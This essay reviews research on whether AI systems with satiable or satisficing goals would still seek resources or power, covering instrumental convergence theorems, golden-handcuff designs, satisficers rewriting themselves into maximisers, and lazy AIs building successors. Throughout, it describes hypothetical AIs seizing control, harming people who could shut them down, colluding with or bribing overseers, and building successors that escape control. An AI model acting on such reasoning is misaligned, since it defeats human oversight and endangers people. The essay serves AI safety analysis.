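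*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) aims to make an agent more wary of unfamiliar schemes. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a great deal.

For example, suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 from ordinary work and could get 1 from a new scheme. If the scheme's worst result were a reward of 0, the agent would accept up to a 10% chance of it. If the worst result were −999, the agent would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance.

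The handcuffs work as long as the agent considers its familiar routine safe. If it came to believe that the routine would probably lead to −L, it would have a strong reason to try something else. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore hand control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI, whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. They prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a sufficiently short computer program can recognise before one of its mentors has caused it.

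The guarantee depends on how good the mentors are, and it also rules out good events that no mentor can bring about. The agent in the proofs isn't computable, so developers would need an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### All-or-nothing rewards

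Suppose an AI cares only about getting the full reward for a task, so that partial reward is worth nothing to it and a larger reward is worth no more than the full one. Seizing control could benefit this AI only by raising its chance of getting the full reward. If honest work earns the full reward 95% of the time, the AI would seize control only if the attempt had more than a 95% chance of success. By contrast, an AI that valued larger rewards might take a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting its reward to a million.

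People could keep an AI that values reward as all or nothing honest by making honest work likely to succeed and takeovers likely to fail. Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AIs' easily satisfied preferences relies on a similar comparison between cooperation and takeover. A reward program that outputs only 0 or 1 isn't enough, because an AI that valued larger numbers could replace the program. The limit has to be part of how the AI values reward.

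All-or-nothing rewards work badly when the task is hard. If the AI expects honest work to succeed only 30% of the time, it would prefer a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success. Mistakes by its overseers have a similar effect. Suppose that in a fifth of the cases where it has done the task honestly, they wrongly accuse it of tampering and withhold the reward. Its chance of success from honest work then falls from 95% to 76%, and it would accept up to a 24% risk of failure in an attempt to seize control. Stricter monitoring that led to more false accusations could therefore make tampering more attractive, even if it also caught more tampering.

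An AI's willingness to take risks also depends on how much of the future it treats as a single task. An all-or-nothing reward for an afternoon's work makes it cautious, but one that depends on the whole future could make it desperate. Suppose the AI counts itself successful only if its reward stays at the maximum for 10,000 consecutive days. With a daily failure risk of 0.001, its chance of success is about 1 in 22,000. If seizing control would cut the daily risk to 0.0001, the chance would rise to 37%, so the AI would accept more than a 99.9% risk that the attempt would fail.

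### How an AI that wants little could harm people

An AI might be content with one data centre and one power station and still see people as a threat, because they could unplug it. The danger to people depends on what else could shut the AI down. If its hardware often breaks and human technicians repair it, harming people would make the AI more likely to fail. Once it had robots that could do the repairs, people might account for most of the remaining risk to the AI.

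People could also build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even if humanity clearly didn't want the AI's resources, it might create another superintelligence that did. Promising to leave the AI alone wouldn't easily remove this worry, since a promise from one company or government wouldn't bind the others. The AI could prevent rivals by controlling the supply of advanced computer chips, which would take power away from people but wouldn't require killing them.

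A rival AI would not necessarily protect people. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen argues that two similarly powerful reward-maximising agents would probably cooperate, because a system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards. Neither would gain much from a fight, and they could agree to leave humans out.

Even if the AI didn't consider people a threat, its gathering of resources might kill them as a side effect. The scale of this harm depends on how much the AI uses. An AI that needed only one power station might do no more damage than the power station does. But protecting a goal can take far more resources than achieving it. Painting the car takes only a tin of paint, while defending it against every possible attacker might take a large part of the planet.

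If an AI's developers can easily satisfy it, other people can easily bribe it too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that adversaries might manipulate such AIs into helping to disempower the developers. Cohen describes a similar danger when developers use moderately capable AIs to oversee a much more capable one. The more capable AI could offer to create a helper that would take over the world and give all of them maximal reward forever. Overseers that cared only about reward would have no reason to refuse, and they would only have to not raise the alarm.

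## Do final goals lead to resource acquisition?

The instrumental convergence thesis applies far beyond satisfied AIs protecting what they have. Sceptics reply that final goals need not imply resource acquisition. The thesis allows exceptions, so it and the sceptics' claim can both be true. The dispute is about how common the exceptions are and whether the AIs people build are likely to be among them.

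### The premises behind the inference

To get from "this agent has a final goal" to "this agent will acquire resources", we need at least four premises.

1. More resources would make the agent more likely to succeed, or let it succeed more fully.
2. Acquiring the resources costs the agent less than it gains from them.
3. The agent cares about results far enough ahead for the resources to pay off.
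4. The goal itself doesn't rule out acquiring them.

According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI safety, an agent would use every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one joule more. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. So does the goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, because the energy of one more star could always make the button slightly safer. An agent that already has all it needs does not meet the condition. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent that has no use for more resources because its only goal is to end its own existence and it can do so immediately.

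Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to almost anyone, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take time they would rather spend on other things and might well fail. The second premise likewise fails for an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, since any time it spent hoarding resources or developing technology would delay the delivery.

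Some people expect acquiring resources to have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that the second premise would nearly always hold. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's goals. That is true of drawbacks such as harm to people, which an AI might or might not mind. But better technology reduces the energy needed to build a solar panel, whatever the agent wants.

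The third premise depends on how long a new resource takes to make up for the production lost in acquiring it. Suppose an AI has one machine that makes 100 paperclips a day, and it could halt production for ten days to build a second. After T days it will have 100 × T clips if it doesn't build the machine, and 200 × (T − 10) if it does. Building yields more clips only if T is more than 20. An AI that counts only the next two weeks' clips would make 1,400 without building and 800 by building, so it has no reason to build. An AI that counts the whole year's clips would nearly double its output by building.

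The fourth premise fails if the goal limits how the agent may achieve it. For example, an AI might want to make as many paperclips as it can from the materials in its warehouse without acquiring anything else. People's goals have many such limits. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of a person's goals, but the person wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. Most people also care about others' welfare, fairness and the law.

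A goal that can be fully met makes the first premise false only once the agent has met it and is certain it will stay met. Until then, all four premises may hold.

Even when more resources would help an agent achieve its goal, it might acquire very little. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that some things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, nearly everyone pursues money to some degree, but few people rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument for the first claim doesn't establish the third.

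### When taking resources is optional

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, asked when an agent would take resources from a part of the universe it doesn't care about, such as the part where people live. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at each step. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in any other. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and it picks a plan with the highest utility.

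The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that replaces all the resources it uses and produces something extra. For example, a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

The first theorem covers an agent that is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch. If the agent's best plan for the other regions leaves enough spare resources to start the cheap lunch, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region. The second theorem adds the condition that the extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly more elsewhere, in which case all its best plans take them. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's score can vary by at most 5 points and the resources would add more than 5 points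 elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

Only the first theorem applies to an agent that has fully met its goal. Extra resources can't raise its utility, so it is indifferent between taking and leaving them. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it for one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in its own region and doesn't care about the region where people live.

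Suppose each of the two regions has four bits. If the agent's own bits are all 0, it burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn its own into 1s. If three of its bits are 0, it burns at least three of the people's bits and has no preference about the fourth. If its bits are already all 1, it has no reason to burn any, and whether the people's region survives depends on how the agent breaks ties.

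The people's region isn't safe even if the agent cares about it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent wants 1s there too, it will turn that region's bits into 1s or burn them, leaving at most a single 0. People who wanted some other pattern there would lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI could take Earth's energy as well as the much larger amount in space, so the abundance of energy in space is no reason to expect it to leave humanity alone. It would spare Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which seems unlikely when each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day. They also expect such an AI to trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

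This reply works for an agent that always wants more. The abundance of energy in space does matter for an agent with a satiable goal, which won't need Earth's energy once it has gathered enough from the asteroids. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and cares only about the final state, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether the goal is met and the need to keep it met. If extra resources reduced either problem, they would raise the agent's expected utility, and by the reasoning of the second theorem the agent would take them if this gain exceeded the utility it lost in acquiring them.

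### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which behavior would be best for most goals. (Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained agents generally don't try to obtain reward.) Their model is a Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

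They define "most" by reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way. An action tends to be better for most reward functions if, whichever function we start with, the action is better than the alternative under at least as many of the resulting functions as it is worse.

For example, suppose an agent can either settle in one of three rooms or be switched off, and each option is permanent. The four options have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Being off has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. If there were 999 rooms and every reward was different, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the possible orders.

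Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that maximise average reward and apply it to the game *Pac-Man*. A player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

The agent's choice also depends on its horizon. If it cares only about the next step, it goes through whichever door has the highest reward immediately behind it, regardless of how many rooms lie beyond.

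The result is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without acquiring resources, for example by walking to its favourite room and staying there forever. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that gaining power can be a detour. In one small example, an action leads to a state from which the agent could do better on average across goals, but only a third of reward functions make that action optimal. Under the rest, the agent can reach what is rewarded more directly.

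Goals that are easy to satisfy weaken the result further. Suppose three of the four options have a reward of 1 and the other has 0. Being off is worse than staying alive only when being off has the reward of 0, which happens in a quarter of the shuffled versions. In the other three-quarters, the agent is indifferent. The theorem still holds, because no version makes being off strictly better. But since the agent is indifferent in most versions, the theorem gives us little reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

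Thorstad raises a more basic problem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something trivial, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 997 states and the world outside has three rooms, the best of the 1,000 states is in Dreamland 99.7% of the time, so by the same counting argument most agents would choose to go there.

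If the prediction about Dreamland is right, the danger that Turner and colleagues identified has an easy solution. A defender would more likely reply that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are nearly all the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it means that we can't use the number of states to predict what an agent will do. The outside world probably offers more outcomes that matter to an agent than Dreamland does, but that is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

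### What random desires favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what the AI would then tend to choose. Each "world", meaning a complete way history could go, gets a score for how well it satisfies the AI. Before the draw, every world has the same expected score, and each is as likely to score a given amount above that average as below it. The scores are independent, so we can't infer how much the AI likes one world from how much it likes another.

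Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But when it has three or more to choose from, some may be more likely than others to rank first, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. A plan certain to lead to one world may have a very high or very low expected utility, while a plan that could lead to many worlds has an expected utility averaged over them, which is rarely extreme. If the utilities of worlds follow a bell curve, the spread of a plan's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. The relative spread is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin flip between two worlds, and 0.32 for ten equally likely worlds. Plans with a wider spread are more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be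 modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The agent is also more likely to choose acts that leave it more choices later. For example, a game might offer a different prize on each of five days and end when the agent takes one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

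The agent also tends to preserve its own desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them so that it will certainly choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

Gallow denies that these biases amount to a general tendency to survive or acquire resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Playing has a one in six chance of killing the agent, but if it survives, it gets the same choice again. The bias towards acts that may allow more choices would make it more likely to play. New technology often has unpredictable results, so the bias against chance might make an agent less likely to develop it. Gallow concludes that random desires don't make survival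 or resource acquisition more likely than not.

Critics object that the models leave out the actions at issue. People want to know how often the agent's best plan begins with acquiring resources, and comparing plans two at a time doesn't show this. Suppose an agent could carry out any of 2 plans with what it has, or any of 10 others if it first acquired more resources. If all 12 are equally likely to be best, the agent's best plan begins with acquiring resources 83% of the time, even though in any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one.

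This example relies on Gallow's own bias towards acts that allow more choices. The disagreement is therefore about whether acquiring resources usually makes more plans available, and whether the unpredictability of those plans cancels the advantage. The critics seem to be right about many ordinary resources, since someone with more energy and computing power can usually still do what they could do before, and more. But the example ignores what it takes to acquire those resources, which Gallow rightly insists on counting.

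The assumption that scores are independent is also unrealistic. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, resources can help it change the world a lot in a direction it prefers, even if they don't increase the number of plans it can choose from.

The independence assumption also nearly excludes satiable goals. In Gallow's model, the probability that two worlds have the same score is zero, so the agent always has a single favourite world. An agent that wanted only a finished batch of paperclips would be equally satisfied by very many worlds, so we can learn little from the model about how such an agent would behave.

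### Easy to please and hard to please

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to isolate what is true in the thesis. It models an agent moving through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. Tarsney assumes we know almost nothing about these utilities. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as one that shuffles the same utilities among the outcomes, no type of utility function is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

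In this model, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If position A lets the random agent do everything that position B does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. If, whatever B offers, A also lets the agent shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other, the agent will almost certainly choose A and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

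Tarsney thinks these results lend some support to more specific claims. Survival usually adds to an agent's options, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which would give it roughly the same prospects as dying. The results apply less clearly to money, energy and computing power, because we have to idealise a good deal to suppose that these help with every possible goal.

Gallow warns that such results can become trivial. If "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends that one can have without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that the basic results are elementary but thinks they are informative, because they imply that some agents would take risks to gain power.

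They have limited use for predicting behaviour, for two reasons. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. And no measure of power can rank every pair of positions by which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one and leave the others with a probability of one-third each, or raise the probability of one to one-half and leave the others with one-sixth each.

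| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to bring about the one good outcome. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't tell which option it will choose. An agent with a satiable goal may closely resemble the easily pleased one, and if so, it would value protection more than power. The motives described earlier that might lead a satisfied AI to keep acquiring resources were also about protection.

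The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the model, no position is better than absolute power for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to have reason to seek such power, unless seeking it would require great sacrifice or their prospects are already very good without it.

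A nearly satisfied agent would try to take control only if it were almost sure to succeed. The same is true of an AI with an all-or-nothing reward that it will probably earn through honest work. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what future AIs will do if they live in a world of many competing powers, where no one can hope for absolute control.

Tarsney leaves several other questions open. An agent might dislike seeking power, whatever it would gain. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to conflict.

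### Whether counting predicts what training produces

Theorists disagree about which goals to count when judging whether most goals favour a strategy. Turner and colleagues count the goals produced by shuffling rewards between states. Arbital suggests considering utility functions that a short computer program could express, and calls a strategy convergent if at least 90% of them would favour it. These methods could give different answers about the same strategy, and neither describes how developers train an AI, a process that doesn't select goals at random.

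Thorstad compares an agent with someone who could help an old lady cross the road or rob her. Someone who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100 would rob her if those numbers were swapped. If we add blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling the person's values among the options would lead to a crime. But that doesn't make a crime any more likely, because the person's values came from their upbringing, not from shuffling. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and training data could similarly learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

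Turner and colleagues concede that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good one. But they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the results to many other ways of making decisions. These are all "retargetable", meaning that someone could aim them at different outcomes by changing their settings. Useful training processes are often retargetable, and as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the settings leads to power-seeking. The extended results don't assume that the agent is optimal, but they are still about the share of possible settings, and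 developers don't choose settings at random either.

How far training misses its intended goal is therefore crucial. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that advanced language models would make this kind of mistake, because they understand far more about what people want. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence about how an AI would act. Turner makes the general point that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

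Most strings of letters are gibberish, which suggests that a typist who hits a random key will probably not produce a word. Similarly, counting goals might suggest what to expect if training gave an AI a more or less random goal. But we can't work out from these counts how often typists make mistakes or how often training goes wrong.

But training errors may not be random. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it kept collecting them after they had stopped being useful. Turner imagines AIs that similarly come to value survival and resources for their own sake because these helped with their training tasks. Resource acquisition would be more common than we would expect from counting possible goals if that happened often, and less common if training tended to produce AIs that cared only about finishing the current task.

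### What the exceptions establish

Having a final goal does not logically imply acquiring resources, and the agent that delivers the milk is enough to prove it. Gallow proves something more general. If an agent can care about its own actions as well as their results, then for any option in any one-off choice, infinitely many possible desires make that option the best. Therefore, infinitely many goals would lead an agent to take resources, as would infinitely many to leave them alone.

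This doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis. Arbital explicitly exempts agents that have a limited task and also treat any wider effect on the world as undesirable. According to Arbital, most possible agents probably lack one or both of these features, so developers would have to add them deliberately. Arbital describes this as a claim about possible designs, not a forecast of what developers will build.

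Anyone who argues that a satisfied AI would stop therefore needs to show that training is likely to produce one of the exceptions: a goal the AI can meet with what it already has, or some other reason to leave further resources alone, such as a short horizon or an aversion to taking them. The formal models show what follows from a goal once an AI has it, but not how likely training is to produce that goal. A low probability of power-seeking would not by itself be enough to dismiss the concern. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

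## Whether an AI that settles for good enough stays that way

Designers could try to prevent open-ended expansion by changing how an AI chooses between options while keeping its goal the same. A maximiser looks for the best option, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility passes a set threshold, even if a better one exists. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that a satisficing agent behaves differently once it has reached the acceptable range, so satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to optimising.

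### Satisficing and satiable goals

An agent can satisfice without having a satiable goal, and vice versa. For example, a satisficer might value every paperclip equally, with no upper limit, but accept any plan with an expected yield of at least nine. A capped maximiser values paperclips only up to the ninth, but always picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected utility with a cap of 9 | Satisficer | Capped maximiser |
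|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | Accepts | Chooses |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| One-in-a-million chance of a billion, otherwise none | 1,000 | 0.000009 | Accepts | Rejects |

The satisficer's threshold applies to the average, so a wild gamble with a large enough prize meets it. The satisficer won't necessarily take the gamble, because three plans meet the threshold and the threshold doesn't rank them. The capped maximiser applies its limit to each outcome before averaging, so the billion paperclips count as only nine.

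In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes one clear advantage a satisficer has over a capped maximiser. If the satisficer's goal is an expected total of nine paperclips, it meets that goal once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and it has no reason to count them again. A capped maximiser that was 90% sure it had made nine would still gain from checking, so only the capped maximiser has a reason to acquire resources to become more certain.

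The satisficer stays satisfied only while its estimate stays above the threshold. Designers might add a rule that the estimate must never fall below it, but one commenter on Armstrong's post points out that the AI could obey by blinding itself or turning itself off, so that no new evidence could lower the estimate. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* found that a learning agent never settles on an option if its satisfaction threshold is out of reach.

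### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Unless others punish the agent for being a maximiser, it follows that:

expected utility with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge

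A maximiser can therefore pass any threshold that a satisficer can. The satisficer might need a complicated strategy to do so, and it could be simpler to rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the maximiser to find the strategy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have been exceptionally careful to rule this out.

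A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. Sally foresees that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises the expected total to 9. She therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the show begins.

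Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including a commitment to turn down the 9. Armstrong replies that she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. That is true in this game, where only the best strategy meets her threshold. If her threshold were 8, every strategy would meet it, and she would not need to commit herself or rewrite anything.

The usual reply to Armstrong generalises this last case. A satisficer that already expects to pass its threshold is allowed to become a maximiser, but it has no reason to. The reply is correct, but a permitted change can still happen by chance. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans every day, and one plan in a hundred involves becoming a maximiser. It has a 63% chance of making the change within 100 days and a 99% chance within 500. Once it is a maximiser, it has no reason to change back, since that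 would lower its expected utility. The reply is therefore reassuring only if the satisficer also has a rule that favours staying as it is.

Another commenter objects that the satisficer in Armstrong's argument still prefers more paperclips and only has a threshold imposed on top. The commenter compares it to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. If being satisfied were part of the utility function, the agent would gain nothing by becoming an uncapped maximiser. Armstrong replies that such an agent is a maximiser with bounded utility. Both seem to be right, so designers have to choose between a threshold outside the utility function, which the agent may discard, and a cap inside it, which brings back the motive to keep checking that the goal has been met.

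*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that neither rationality nor practical pressure requires an agent to act as though it maximised expected utility, so developers could build AI systems that work more like tools, with a limited scope. This answers the claim that all capable agents must end up as maximisers, but it doesn't show that a particular satisficer will stay a satisficer.

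### Agents that would refuse to maximise

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong later described agents that try to keep expected utility within a range, such as between 8 and 10 paperclips. A satisficer has only a lower limit, so maximising is always acceptable to it. An agent that also has an upper limit would generally not become a maximiser, because it would reject the change if that pushed its expected total above 10.

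These agents can make circular choices that no maximiser would. In Armstrong's example, an agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6, and three actions give it 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must decide beforehand what to choose from each pair that could remain. It can get an average of 5 by choosing 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10.

Refusing to maximise does not make these agents safe. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it completes its task and 0 otherwise, and its designers tell it to keep its expected utility between 0.8 and 0.9. It could seize control of everything that might interfere, making success practically certain, and then abandon the task with a probability of 15%, which would bring its expected utility to 0.85. Armstrong admits that the design doesn't rule out combining an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency, and doesn't think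 the design is really any better than a satisficer.

The agent may also avoid learning things. Someone who wanted to be between 40% and 60% confident of a claim, and already was, would have a reason not to watch a video that settled the matter. One commenter suggests that an agent might get its expected utility into the target range and then destroy itself so that nothing could move it out again. That agent would stop, but Armstrong expects agents that aim for such a range to be highly unstable and usually to rewrite themselves into something else entirely.

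*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) adds a second stage to the choice. The agent first finds policies that keep the expected totals of several measures inside a target set, then chooses among them using performance and safety criteria. Such an agent could reject the takeover and choose an ordinary plan with the same expected utility of 0.85. Its safety would then depend mainly on those criteria, and much less on its willingness to settle for 0.85.

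### Picking at random among good-enough outcomes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that one kind of satisficer tends to gain power even though it is indifferent between many acceptable outcomes. This satisficer chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the outcomes that pass its threshold. The result extends earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues, which covered only optimal agents.

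Their example is a simplified *Pac-Man* in which the player dies immediately, survives and gets a cherry, or survives and gets an apple. These three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the satisficer's threshold is 3, so two endings are always good enough.

| Utility of dying | Number of possible orders | Chance that the satisficer dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |
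| 10 | 2 | 50% |

The satisficer "tends" to survive in the sense that survival is more likely than death in two of the six orders, equally likely in four, and less likely in none. As in the earlier theorems, Turner and Tadepalli count the ways of reassigning utilities to outcomes. Because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, the theorem guarantees at least twice as many orders where survival is more likely as orders where death is more likely. The counts here are two and zero, leaving out the four ties, so they meet this condition.

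The effect looks weak in this example, but it grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose there are 999 ways to survive and one way to die, all with different utilities, and the best 500 outcomes meet the threshold. The satisficer then has at most a 1 in 500 chance of dying, however the utilities are assigned. Similarly, if having more resources lets an agent bring about many more outcomes, most of the acceptable outcomes would probably require it to acquire those resources first.

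The satisficer chooses an outcome at random and then acts competently to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A *Pac-Man* player that pressed random buttons, by contrast, would soon die.

The count of reassigned goals doesn't measure how likely developers are to build such an agent, and it can be hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner's online summary of the paper, one commenter constructs a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In such a case, the result can't be read as a ranking of what most agents prefer.

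The theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't help. It wouldn't cover a satisficer that chose the least disruptive acceptable outcome, because disruption would count separately from utility.

### Lazy AI and harder-working successors

Effort is an obvious way to choose among acceptable plans, and a lazy satisficer would pick the plan that took the least work. But that plan may be to build a harder-working AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lazy person doing, which is why they say that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". A lazy AI might even rewrite itself to be less lazy, if that took little effort.

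Simply increasing the AI's aversion to effort makes this problem worse. Suppose the AI gains 1 point when a task is completed, but loses 0.3 for the effort of doing it itself or 0.05 for the effort of building a helper to do it. It nets 0.7 by working and 0.95 by delegating. If its designers double the penalty for effort, these scores become 0.4 and 0.9, so the advantage of delegating grows from 0.25 to 0.5.

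Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people who seem lazy are a misleading guide, because they may only lack easy ways to get more. They say they have asked people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would wish away malaria if they met a reliable and friendly genie. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of their supplement, they note that many lazy-seeming people grab all the resources they can in a board game.

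Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers have commercial reasons not to want a lazy AI. Users want an AI to work hard on their requests, and developers have already retrained AIs that acted a bit lazy to make them push harder. Difficult work such as developing medical treatments needs persistence and initiative, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to train an AI to be useful without also training it to persevere. An international project that didn't need to make a profit could penalise AIs for doing more than a task required, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect even this to produce only superficial restraint.

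Designers could answer the argument about helpers by making the AI count a helper's effort as its own. In the example above, if the helper does the same work with the same effort of 0.3, delegating takes 0.35 in total, so the AI prefers to do the job itself. A helper that carried on working after the job was done would add still more effort. Designers could also penalise side effects, such as using computers the task didn't need, or penalise building any new agent.

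These penalties work only if the AI can recognise what they cover. A helper might be a copy of the AI, a short script, or a company that the AI has persuaded to take over the work. Armstrong agrees with a commenter on his 2011 post that a rule against becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky to write. Another commenter points out that a satisficer might build a paperclip machine that copies itself, which would be far from a maximiser but still extremely dangerous. The replies show that an AI that settles for good enough need not build a successor that never stops, but designers don't yet have a reliable way to specify an AI that wouldn't.

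The commercial argument is stronger against an AI that gives up early than against one that finishes the job and then stops. Customers who ask for a report want a complete one, but they don't want the AI to keep renting servers to recheck the spelling. Companies therefore have some reason to want AIs that stop when the job is done, at least for ordinary tasks. That reason is weaker for long, open-ended projects, where the customer can't say in advance how much is enough.

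### Sampling from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit how hard an AI optimises, which she called quantilisation in her 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Designers start with a base distribution, a list of possible actions weighted by probability, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction, and picks one of those at random according to its weight.

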